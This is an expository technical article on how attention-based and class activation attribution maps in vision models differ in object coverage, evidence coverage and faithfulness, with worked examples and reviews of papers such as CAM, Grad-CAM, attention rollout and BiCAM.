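# Spatial coverage and faithfulness of attention-based attribution maps in vision models

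## What is an attention-based attribution map, and what do coverage and faithfulness mean?

An attribution map is a grid of scores over an image, where each score estimates how much that region contributed to one output of a vision model. It is usually shown as a heat map, with the highest scores in red. Many maps are built from values the model already computes, either the activations of its internal layers or the attention weights it uses to combine information from different parts of the image. Researchers use attribution maps to check what a classifier relies on, to locate objects without hand-drawn outlines and, in medicine, to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

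A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, can correctly identify a photograph of a briard, a long-haired French sheepdog, while its attribution map for "briard" highlights only the dog's head. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced one of the standard methods for making these maps, includes a similar briard example.

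The heat-map may be small because the network recognised the dog's breed from the head alone. The map would look the same if the network had also used the coat and legs but the map left them out.

### Maps from convolutional classifiers

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where and how strongly its pattern occurred. The network uses the last feature maps to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution maps usually explain the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "briard", a dog breed, can also rise when another breed's logit falls.

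The class activation map, or CAM, is the method of Zhou and colleagues. In their networks only an averaging step stands between the last feature maps and the classifier. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the classifier's weight from that feature map to class $c$. The CAM for class $c$ adds up the $K$ feature maps, each multiplied by its weight:

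$$M_c(x,y)=w_1^c f_1(x,y)+w_2^c f_2(x,y)+\dots+w_K^c f_K(x,y).$$

The network averages each feature map before applying the weights, but the order doesn't affect the total. If the bias term is zero, the cells of $M_c$ therefore add up to the logit $S_c$, up to a constant factor. For example, if the briard map sums to 12 and the cells over the head sum to 9, those cells contributed three quarters of the score.

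However, the map is exact only for cells of the last layer, not for pixels. Each cell is computed through many convolutions from an area of the image much larger than its own square, so a cell over the head can also respond to the neck and shoulders. Enlarging the small grid (14 by 14 in two of the three networks) to the size of the photograph doesn't account for this larger area.

CAM also needs a particular architecture. Zhou and colleagues had to cut layers off existing networks and retrain them, in most cases at a cost of one or two points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by taking the weights from gradients. They measure how much the logit $S_c$ would change with each cell of a feature map, average over the $Z$ cells, and use the result as that feature map's weight:

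$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)},\qquad L_c(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which keeps only the regions that count as evidence for the class. In a network with the architecture CAM requires, $\alpha_k^c$ is proportional to $w_k^c$, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. In any other network, the gradient is a local linear approximation to the layers between the feature maps and the logit, and the sum of the scores no longer has a particular meaning.

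### Maps from attention

An attention map is a grid of non-negative weights that a model applies to image regions when computing its output. It becomes an attribution map only when someone uses it to explain that output.

The simplest kind comes from a small module added to a convolutional network. Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, describe the usual design. A convolutional layer followed by ReLU takes the feature maps and produces several attention maps $A_1,\dots,A_M$, 32 of them in their experiments on birds, cars and aircraft, each meant to settle on a part such as a wing. The network multiplies the features by each map and averages:

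$$h_i=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}X(x,y)\,A_i(x,y),$$

where $X(x,y)$ is the vector of all feature values at one of the $H\times W$ positions. The classifier then receives the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_M$ joined end to end. A weight of zero in $A_i$ really does remove that position from $h_i$, which gives these maps a better claim to be part of the model's working than a heat-map drawn afterwards. But a large weight need not mean a large contribution. The features at that position may be close to zero, or the classifier may give them little weight.

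Vision transformers have attention throughout. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, called a token. An image of $H\times W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ gives $N=HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. They add one more, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final state goes to the classifier. In every layer each token forms a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, and collects the values of all the tokens according to how well its query matches their keys:

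$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SA}=Av,$$

with $D_h$ the length of the query and key vectors. $A$ has one row for each token, and every row sums to one. The class token's row, with its weight on itself left out and the rest arranged as a 14 × 14 grid, is the attention map that most people have in mind when they speak of what a vision transformer attends to. There are many of these. The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers with 12 attention "heads" working in parallel in each, hence 144 such grids for a single image.

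The last layer's grid is the popular choice, and it has an obvious weakness. By then each patch's token has already gathered information from other patches, so weight on a "head" token may be weight on information that came from the coat. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the attention matrices over the heads of a layer, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection (the path by which a token's old content is carried forward and added to the new), and multiply the layers together:

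$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

The map is the class token's row of $R$. Each patch's entry is the product of the weights along a path from that patch up to the class token, summed over all such paths.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: the class token, one patch of the briard's head and one of its coat. In the first layer, the head token puts 0.6 of its attention on the coat and 0.4 on itself, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token puts 0.9 on the head and 0.1 on the coat, so the last-layer map assigns 90% to the head. In rollout, the mixing changes the class token's second-layer weights to 0.45 on the head, 0.05 on the coat and 0.5 on itself, and the head token's first-layer weights to 0.7 on itself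 and 0.3 on the coat. The head ends with 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 and the coat with 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.185, so the coat gets 37% of the weight that reaches the patches.

It is unclear whether 37% is closer to the truth. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanked out one input word at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those changes, and rollout had 0.71 (a value of 1 would mean the same order of importance). In a second language model, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, both correlated poorly with input gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout was therefore clearly better than raw attention in one small model but barely better in another, and neither model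 handled images.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that attention rollout also omits the value and output projections, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward layers between attention steps. Rollout's even split between attention and residual is a convention, since nothing in a trained network fixes the proportion at a half. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) writes the general factor as $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha A$, and rollout is the case $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

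Rollout's formula doesn't include a class, either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token, regardless of which class then scores highest. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM gives one map for "boxer" and another for "tiger cat", while rollout and last-layer attention each give only one map. Treating either of those single maps as the reason for "boxer" is the reader's own inference, since the map isn't specific to that class.

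### Coverage

Coverage asks how much of some target area a map marks, and there are two targets worth keeping apart. Let $B$ be the area the map marks, $O$ the object as a human annotator outlined it, and $E$ the regions that the model causally uses, meaning those whose alteration changes the output. Then

$$\text{object coverage}=\frac{|B\cap O|}{|O|},\qquad \text{evidence coverage}=\frac{|B\cap E|}{|E|}.$$

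The briard map has low object coverage, which can be computed from an outline of the dog. Its evidence coverage is unknown without an experiment that changes parts of the photograph and measures the effect on the logit. A map that marks the entire photograph scores 1 on both, so neither score means much without a penalty for marking too much.

Both also depend on a cut-off, since a map has graded scores and $B$ is an area without scores. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's peak, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) used 25% to divide objects into regions. If the briard's coat scores 22% of the peak, only the 15% and 20% cut-offs include it, even though the map and the model are the same in all three cases.

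Maruf and colleagues also show how easily the two kinds of coverage can be confused. They divided each outlined object in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of annotated photographs, into the part where the CAM exceeds the 25% cut-off and the part where it falls below. Segmentations made from CAMs, with a cut-off tuned separately for best overlap, recovered 93.8% of the first part and 43.7% of the second. These figures are useful for measuring object coverage. But they call the second part "non-discriminative" and describe it as contributing little to the classifier's decision, even though they define it by the CAM's own scores. That definition does not require testing whether the classifier still predicts "bird" when the bird's body is removed. If the CAM missed evidence the classifier used, the definition would label that evidence non-discriminative.

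### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties of an explanation that earlier work had often merged. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An attribution map is plausible to the extent that it highlights what a person would point to, and faithful to the extent that its scores match the effect of changing each region on the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because, they argue, any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

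They also argue that human judgement and labels should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people cannot know in advance what the model does. Even close overlap between the map and the outline of the dog is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines faithfulness more strictly for medical images. A faithful map must identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This definition requires full evidence coverage and also penalizes maps that include extra regions, which coverage alone does not.

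The four measures can easily give different results in the briard example. In the table below, a dog breeder judges plausibility and points at the head when asked why the dog is a briard.

| The network uses | The map marks | Object coverage | Evidence coverage | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the head | the head | low | full | high | high |
| head and coat equally | the head | low | partial | low | high |
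| the head | the whole dog, evenly | full | full | low | middling |
| the grass behind the dog | the grass | none | full | high | low |
| the grass behind the dog | the whole dog, evenly | full | none | low | middling |

A map can have perfect coverage of both kinds and still be unfaithful. If the network uses only the dog's head, an even map of the whole dog scores the coat as highly as the head, although changing the coat does not affect the network's output. A map can also be highly faithful with incomplete evidence coverage. If the coat has a small effect and a correspondingly small score, the scores are right, but a strict cut-off still removes the coat from the marked area.

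Measured cases exist as well. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM marked the face and hairstyle, hardly what a person would offer as grounds for "nurse". The map seems to have been broadly right all the same: the network was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses, and after the team rebalanced the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. (That is indirect support. Covering the hair in the test pictures would have been a direct check.)

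They tested faithfulness directly on a different set of 2,510 photographs by masking patches, recording how the class score changed, and comparing those changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Even 0.254 is a weak correlation, and it falls well short of showing that the red area of a Grad-CAM map is the area that matters.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, measured plausibility (agreement with human gaze) and faithfulness on the same maps, using photographs of Mexican buildings for which gaze records exist. AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through a transformer layer by layer, agreed with human gaze less well than rollout did (0.615 against 0.702 on one common measure, where higher is better). AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion test, which removes regions in the order given by the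 map and records how the output changes (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better). But rollout scored much higher when regions were put back in that order (0.848 against 0.552, where higher is better). The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on whether plausibility or faithfulness is measured, and on which test of faithfulness is used.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that a heat-map can be faithful only if some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. Suppose a model can label a dog "briard" from either its head or its coat alone. Hiding one changes the output little, but hiding both changes it a lot, and a single score per region can't describe that.

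### Intervention and causal consistency

An intervention changes the value of a region, a feature or an attention map while keeping the rest fixed, to see how the output changes. Painting the briard's coat grey and reading the logit is an intervention on the image.

Rao and colleagues intervene on the attention map instead. In the notation of causal inference, $do(A=\bar A)$ means that the map takes the value $\bar A$ whatever the image would have produced. They keep the features $X$ as they were, put a random, uniform or reversed map in place of the learned one, and take the difference between the predictions $Y$:

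$$Y_{\text{effect}}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar A\sim\gamma}\big[\,Y(A,X)-Y(do(A=\bar A),X)\,\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the distribution from which the substitutes come. The learned map is the factual attention and the substitute is the counterfactual attention. If the logit for "briard" is 12 with the learned map and 7 on average with random ones, the effect is 5.

The 5 means only that the output depends on the map as a whole, relative to the chosen substitutes. It does not show that the cells with the largest weights lie over the regions that matter most, or that those regions belong to the dog. A module that had learned to weight the grass, with a classifier trained to use the grass, would also show a large effect, so learning about the head requires an intervention on the head itself.

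An attribution map is causally consistent if, after an augmentation, the regions it credits are still the ones whose alteration changes the output. An augmentation here is any systematic change to the images, such as hiding parts of them or blending two together, made either during training or when computing the map. If the dogs' heads were hidden at random during training, the network may have learned to use the coat. A wider map is then causally consistent if painting the coat grey lowers the logit in this network, regardless of its effect in a network trained without the augmentation. If the images are augmented only when computing the map, the network still uses the same evidence, so a wider map can be an improvement only if the earlier map left some of that evidence out.

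The word "consistency" has other technical senses. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows, which is unrelated to augmentation. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a third sense, in which explanations are consistent if they stay similar when the input changes slightly. A map that always marked the centre of the photograph would be perfectly consistent in this third sense.

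"Attribution" is ambiguous too. So far it has meant feature attribution, which identifies the regions that mattered to an output. Model attribution identifies the generator that made a fake image. *Learning Counterfactually Decoupled Attention for Open-World Model Attribution* (2025) presents CDAL, a model attribution method that has to handle images from both known generators and generators absent from its labelled training data. It uses factual and counterfactual attention maps, so its vocabulary overlaps almost entirely with that of Rao and colleagues. Its headline result is a gain of 11.27 points over an earlier method, CPL, on images from novel generators, measured by the adjusted Rand index, which scores how well a grouping matches the true one. A detector could group fakes by source very well even if its attention maps misplaced the traces it relies on.

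## Why do maps from convolutional classifiers mark only part of an object?

Much of what researchers know about maps that mark only part of an object comes from weakly supervised semantic segmentation, which trains a network to outline objects using labels that name only the classes in each image. Researchers keep the cells of a class activation map that are above some cut-off and use them as a rough outline to train a second network. A map that marks a sheep's head but misses its body makes a poor outline. The usual measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the marked region and the true outline divided by the total area they cover together. Papers report the average over classes, called mIoU. Unlike object coverage, IoU also falls when a map marks too much.

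The original CAM does badly by this measure, and recent papers still report the problem. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) report an mIoU for CAM of 46.5% on the training images of PASCAL VOC and 20.2% on the validation images of MS COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes. They write that maps from existing methods cover large objects incompletely and spill into the background around small ones. They also note that most of these methods aimed instead to show what contributes to a prediction.

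A map can mark only the head for either of two reasons. Training may leave the network relying on little besides the head, or the network may also use the body, but the steps that turn scores into a marked area remove the body from the map.

### Training can stop at the easiest part

Consider a network that has to tell briards from other dogs. Its margin $m$ on a training picture is the logit in favour of the right answer, which is positive when the network is right. The logistic loss and the size of its slope are

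$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the network gives the right and wrong answers equal probability. At a margin of 5, where it gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, the slope is about 0.0067.

Gradient descent changes each classifier weight in proportion to this slope multiplied by the average activation of the matching feature. Suppose the network learns the head first and reaches a margin of 5 from the head alone. Even if the coat's activations are as strong as before, a training step now changes the coat's weight by only about 1/75 as much as at the start. The slope never reaches zero, so the coat's weight keeps growing, but more slowly as the margin increases. With many classes and a softmax, the corresponding slope is one minus the probability of the right class, and growth slows in the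 same way.

This argument holds only if the head is visible in nearly every picture. A briard photographed from behind still has a margin near zero, so training on that picture updates the coat's weight at the full rate.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect of how often features occur. When either of two features could identify a class by itself, but one occurs in every example and the other in only some, the network learns the rarer one more slowly. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs where light intensity also separated the classes, the network did not learn whiskers or body shapes, although the pictures still showed them.

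*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate them, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is just enough to tell the classes apart, the network uses only that coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

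The paper also proves a more general result. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1>s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the two features are coupled during training, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

so a stronger dominant feature means a weaker final response to the other. The proof covers two classes and two features, in a very wide network whose output is close to a linear function of its parameters. The experiments go beyond those conditions, but the theory concerns features rather than attribution maps, and a feature in this sense is not a region. Shaggy fur covers a briard's head and coat alike, so a network that learned fur first could reach a low loss and still have a wide map. Starvation leads to small maps only where the feature learned first occupies a small part of the object.

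A network that had learned only the head would still label the dog a briard if someone replaced its coat with a poodle's. *Gradient Starvation* calls this excessive invariance. A map that marks only the head is correct for that network, and only a change in training could make it use the coat. For instance, hiding the heads in some training pictures would work, because it brings the margin on those pictures back towards zero. The same paper points out that ignoring weaker features can reduce overfitting when the test images share the dominant one, so relying on the head isn't always a defect.

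A map can also leave out parts of an object that resemble other classes. Chen and Sun (2023), in *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, argue that training discards regions that would confuse one class with another. For photographs of buses, they compared the map for "bus" with the maps for "car" and "train". The upper part of the bus scored highly for "car" and the front for "train", and the map for "bus" left out both. They say the problem is clearest when the network has few classes to learn.

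The missing regions may have a weight near zero for "bus", in which case the network makes little use of them. They may instead have a negative weight and so count against "bus". ReLU then removes them from the map even though changing them would change the output, so the map has low evidence coverage.

### The last layer as a bottleneck

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, place most of the loss in the network's final layer. They start from the information bottleneck, the idea that a network trained to classify compresses its input while keeping what the task needs. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so information about the image $X$ can never increase along the way:

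$$I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2)\ge\dots\ge I(X;T_L)\ge I(X;\hat Y).$$

Here $T_l$ stands for the features of layer $l$, $\hat Y$ for the prediction, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

To see where the information disappears, one study trained a small network to tell handwritten 2s from 8s. The study added a circle to the 2 or a square to the 8, at a random position, in 10% of the images. The shape reveals the class, but the network can also classify the image from the digit alone. The study measured how strongly each pixel affected each layer. The background's influence fell early. The influence of the digit and the shape declined gradually through the convolutional layers, and the shape's influence almost vanished at the final classification layer.

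They attribute this to the output sigmoid or softmax, which flattens out at high values. However, their final measurement uses the logit, which the network computes before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is also one-to-one, so it can't discard information by itself. It can flatten the loss during training and so leave the classifier with small weights for the added shape, but that is the saturation argument again. The shape's rarity would also tend to keep those weights small.

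Lee, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a VOC classifier without its final activation function, and the mIoU of its maps rose from 48.8% to 56.5%. Removing the activation function may not account for the whole gain, because the procedure also pooled features from weakly scoring regions and summed the maps from successive fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so the wider maps are not evidence that the original classifier used the whole object.

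The same paper repeats an observation by Bae and others that the last feature maps contain a lot of information about the whole object, most of which the classification layer filters out. If so, a method that uses the feature maps directly can find the sheep's body even if the network's output hardly depends on it.

### Pooling and thresholds can hide what the network uses

Suppose the network does use the body. In a CAM of 7 by 7 cells, two cells over the head score 10 each, fifteen over the body score 1.2 each, and the rest score 0. The class score depends on the sum of the cells, which is 38, and the body supplies 18 of that, or 47%. A cut-off at 15% of the peak is 1.5, which removes all fifteen body cells and leaves only 2 of the object's 17 cells marked. A cut-off at 10% would keep all 17.

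Lee, Kim and Shim (2022) point out in *Threshold Matters in WSSS* that very different maps can have the same pooled score. The table compares the example with three other maps that also add up to 38.

| Scores on the map | Share of the total from the body | Cells marked at 15% of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 19 in each head cell, 0 elsewhere | none | 2, both on the head |
| 10 in each head cell, 1.2 in each body cell | 47% | 2, both on the head |
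| 2.24 in each of the 17 object cells | 88% | 17, the whole object |
| 0.78 in each of the 49 cells | 31% | 49, the whole image |

The loss is the same for all four maps because it depends only on the pooled score. Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021) likewise point out in *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* that training requires a high enough average but does not reward an even spread across the object. The first two maps also have the same marked area, although the body contributes nothing to the score in one and nearly half of it in the other. We therefore cannot tell from the marked area alone whether training or thresholding made it small.

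Lee, Kim and Shim argue that using a single cut-off may harm segmentation more than sparse maps do. For each VOC training image, they found the cut-off that brought the map closest to the object's true outline. These values varied widely and were often far from the 0.15 that they applied to all images. Maps of dining tables usually had such strong peaks that they needed a much lower cut-off, while the best value for televisions differed greatly from image to image. Some maps covered too much of the image even at 0.15. This is good evidence that thresholding affects object coverage, but weaker evidence about what the networks use, because the cut-offs were chosen to match outlines.

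Pooling can also give a small part higher scores per cell than a large part. In *Revisiting Class Activation Mapping for Learning from Imperfect Data*, Bae, Noh and colleagues identify a bias towards higher weights for features that are active over a small area. Suppose a head feature is active in 2 cells and a body feature in 15, with the same strength in every cell, and both contribute equally to the logit. The head's weight must then be 7.5 times the body's. Each body cell reaches only 13% of the peak, so a cut-off at 15% of the peak removes the body even though it contributes as much to the logit as the head.

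They list two further faults in CAM. Some activations inside the object get negative weights, and the cut-off is unstable because it is set relative to the map's maximum. If one head cell in the 7 by 7 example scored 20 instead of 10, a 10% cut-off would rise from 1 to 2, and the body would drop out of the marked area even though its scores hadn't changed. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) adds that the field had no standard way to normalise CAMs, and that poor choices kept many methods from performing as well as they could.

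*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) traces two distortions in the class scores to the softmax classifier: arbitrary shifts in the logits, and the mixing of evidence for and against a class. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes every logit by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But every class's map changes, so two networks with identical predictions can have different CAMs. This shift problem doesn't affect classifiers that use a separate sigmoid for each class, as is usual in segmentation work on VOC.

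### How much of the object has a positive score?

Sun and colleagues measured how much of the object a CAM covers before any thresholding. Using an ordinary VOC classifier, they compared all cells with a score above zero against the true object outlines on the VOC 2012 training set. These cells covered 84% of the object area. The researchers concluded that the classifier had learned most of the object's features and that the activation was merely uneven.

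However, a map that was positive everywhere would have covered 100%, and they do not report how much of the background was positive. They do call the activation "over-complete", and the best single cut-off for their baseline gave an mIoU of only 48.0%. Lowering the cut-off therefore recovers the sheep's body but also marks much of the field. The 84% also counts a cell that scores 0.01 the same as one that scores 10, so it does not show how much of the class score came from outside the brightest region.

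Chen and Sun say that the classifier's weights capture only the discriminative features, the ones that best separate a class from the others. This sounds incompatible with the finding above, but their own example supports a weaker claim. In an invented image of a bird, the head scores 130 and the tail 35, which become 1.00 and 0.27 after division by the peak. The tail's score is weak but clearly positive. They worry that it ends up close to the sky's score, which makes it hard to find one cut-off that works for all images.

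Both claims can be right if "only" means "mostly". If the classifier gives its largest weights to the head and small positive weights to much of the body, most of the object has a positive score while the thresholded map shows the head. The claims would be harder to reconcile if the classifier gave no weight to the body's features, but a cell over the sheep's shoulder can still have a positive score because the area it draws on includes the head. The 84% may therefore overstate how much of the object the classifier has learned to use. The regions that Chen and Sun found missing from their bus maps could belong to the other 16%, where the score was zero or negative.

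Sun and colleagues also suspect that strong regions suppress weaker ones inside the network, through negative weights and batch normalisation in the earlier layers. When they hid the strongest regions and ran the unchanged classifier again, the map highlighted new parts of the object. Suppression would explain this, but so would dividing each new map by its own peak, if that is how the maps are scaled. In the 7 by 7 example, hiding the head makes the body's 1.2 the new peak, so the body turns bright red even though its value has not risen.

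### The amount of training data

*Cross-Image Region Mining with Region Prototypical Network for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that the kind of error in a map depends on how much data the classifier had. With many images per class, the classifier becomes robust to backgrounds, but training also suppresses less distinctive parts of the object, such as a mammal's torso. With few images, parts of the background may happen to separate the classes. For example, if every sheep in a small training set stands on grass, grass predicts "sheep" as well as wool does.

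They tested this by training a baseline classifier on smaller and smaller portions of VOC.

| Share of the training images | mIoU of the baseline maps |
|---|---|
| all 10,582 | 48.3% |
| 1/2 | 48.0% |
| 1/4 | 46.6% |
| 1/8 | 41.1% |
| 1/16 | 18.2% |

The example maps from the smaller datasets mark more of the background, which fits the claim about scarce data. The claim that plentiful data makes maps less complete has much weaker support. mIoU falls both when a map misses part of the object and when it marks extra background, so a steady fall in mIoU does not show whether object coverage rose.

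Sun and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. They say that a classifier responds to most of the object if it has enough data for each class. This is also plausible, because a larger collection contains more sheep with hidden heads, and those pictures train the network to use the body. We would need separate figures for object coverage and background at each training set size to decide between the two views, and neither paper reports them.

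Changing the network made much less difference than cutting the data. Liu and colleagues compared seven standard networks with classification errors from 20.6% to 23.8%, and the mIoU of the networks' ordinary maps stayed between 48.3% and 50.4%.

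## Why does attention in vision transformers mark few patches, and sometimes the wrong ones?

Attention maps from vision transformers also miss much of the object and often mark patches outside it. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested attention rollout on PASCAL VOC with a transformer that divides each photograph into 196 patches. At a cut-off of half the map's range, rollout marked 12% of the target object on average, and only 26% of the marked area lay on that object. On ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject, the figures were 47% and 73%.

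Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, looked only at the highest point of each map. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, rollout's peak fell inside the box around the object 64% of the time. A random point fell inside 61% of the time because the boxes are large. Grad-CAM's peak, on the same transformer, fell inside 93% of the time.

These figures measure object coverage and location, not faithfulness. However, several features of attention can make a map mark few patches, or the wrong ones, regardless of which patches the network uses.

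### Softmax concentrates the weight

In each attention head, the class token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens, so one patch can gain weight only if others lose it. Softmax computes the weights from scores, which measure how well each patch's key matches the class token's query. Leaving aside the class token's weight on itself, suppose one of $N$ patches has a score $s$ above all the others, which are equal. Its weight is

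$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N-1}.$$

When a softmax is applied to 196 patches with equal scores, each patch gets about 0.5% of the attention weight. If one patch scores 4 points higher than the others, which remain equal, it gets 22% of the weight. If it scores 8 points higher, it gets 94%.

The exponential also shrinks the weight of any patch that scores slightly below the best. Suppose 20 patches on a briard's head score 8, 60 patches on its coat score 6, and the 116 background patches score 0. Each coat patch then gets $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of the weight of a head patch. A cut-off at 15% of the peak removes the whole coat, although the coat patches together hold 29% of the weight. Pooling and thresholds cause the same loss in class activation maps, but here a modest difference in scores is enough.

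When one patch has 94% of the weight in a head, the class token takes most of its input there from that patch, so a map that marks only that patch correctly shows the weights.

Su and Luo measured how much the sharpness of softmax affects the finished map. Their method, BiCAM, combines attention with gradients and divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before softmax, which flattens the weights when $T$ is above 1. At $T = 2$, for example, a lead of 8 in the top patch's score shrinks to 4, and the patch's weight falls from 94% to 22%. They compared three temperatures on VOC. To measure faithfulness, they removed patches once from least to most important and once from most to least, then took the difference between the areas under the two curves (higher is better).

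| Temperature | IoU with the object | Object coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 11% | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 59% | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 26% | 0.490 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made the maps cover five times as much of the object, but faithfulness rose by only 0.016. The most faithful maps, at a temperature of 3, covered less than half as much of the object as those at 2. Much of the change in coverage therefore had little to do with how well the maps ranked the patches. The network itself ran at its normal temperature throughout, so the wider maps use weights it never applied.

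### The weight leaves out the value vector

An attention weight is only half of what a patch contributes. The head adds up the patches' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots+a_Nv_N.$$

Suppose one patch has an attention weight of 0.94 and a value vector of length 0.01. The other patches share the remaining 0.06 and have value vectors of length 1 that all point in the same direction. The first patch contributes a vector of length 0.0094, and the others together contribute one of length 0.06. The attention map therefore highlights almost only the first patch, even though it contributes about a sixth as much as the other patches combined.

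Direction matters as well as length. A long value vector may push the class token towards "poodle" and so lower the logit for "briard", but its attention weight is positive either way. Let $w_c$ be the gradient of the logit for class $c$ with respect to the head's output $o$. To a first approximation, patch $j$ contributes

$$a_j\,(v_j\cdot w_c),$$

which can be positive, negative or close to zero. BiCAM adds up this quantity over the heads and over the last eight of the twelve layers, and keeps the negative values. In one of Su and Luo's examples, a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra. The map for "zebra" has the opposite signs. Raw attention weights would be the same for both classes.

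Value vectors also help explain a well-known dispute over text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent text classifiers and found that the predictions often hardly changed. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just the weights.

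The formula for $o$ shows one way shuffling could have no effect. If every patch has the same value vector $v$, the output is $v$ for any weights that sum to one, so even a sharp attention map would have no influence on it. Neighbouring patches of grass or sky may well have similar value vectors, so moving weight between them would change the output little.

However, the dispute is about whether the output depends on the attention weights. An attribution map also requires those weights to correspond to regions of the image, and in a vision transformer they can fail to do so even when shuffling them would change the prediction.

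### Tokens mix before the last layer

By the last layer, a patch's token has gathered information from other patches, as in the toy example for rollout. Attention weight on the "head" token may therefore reflect information from the coat.

The amount of mixing varies between models. As an extreme case, suppose every layer spreads its attention evenly and, as rollout assumes, half of each token comes from attention and half from its earlier content. After twelve layers, only $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, of each token comes directly from its original content, and the rest is an even mixture of the whole image. A real transformer can retain much more, because its attention and the split can both be uneven.

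Two experiments give indirect evidence that the last layer alone is a poor guide to location. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared last-layer attention with rollout on three trained copies of a small transformer. On a deletion test, where lower is better, last-layer attention scored 0.367 and rollout 0.211. Su and Luo found a similar pattern when they varied the number of layers in BiCAM. The last layer alone had a faithfulness of 0.350 and covered 18% of the object, while all twelve layers together had a faithfulness of 0.475 and covered 39%.

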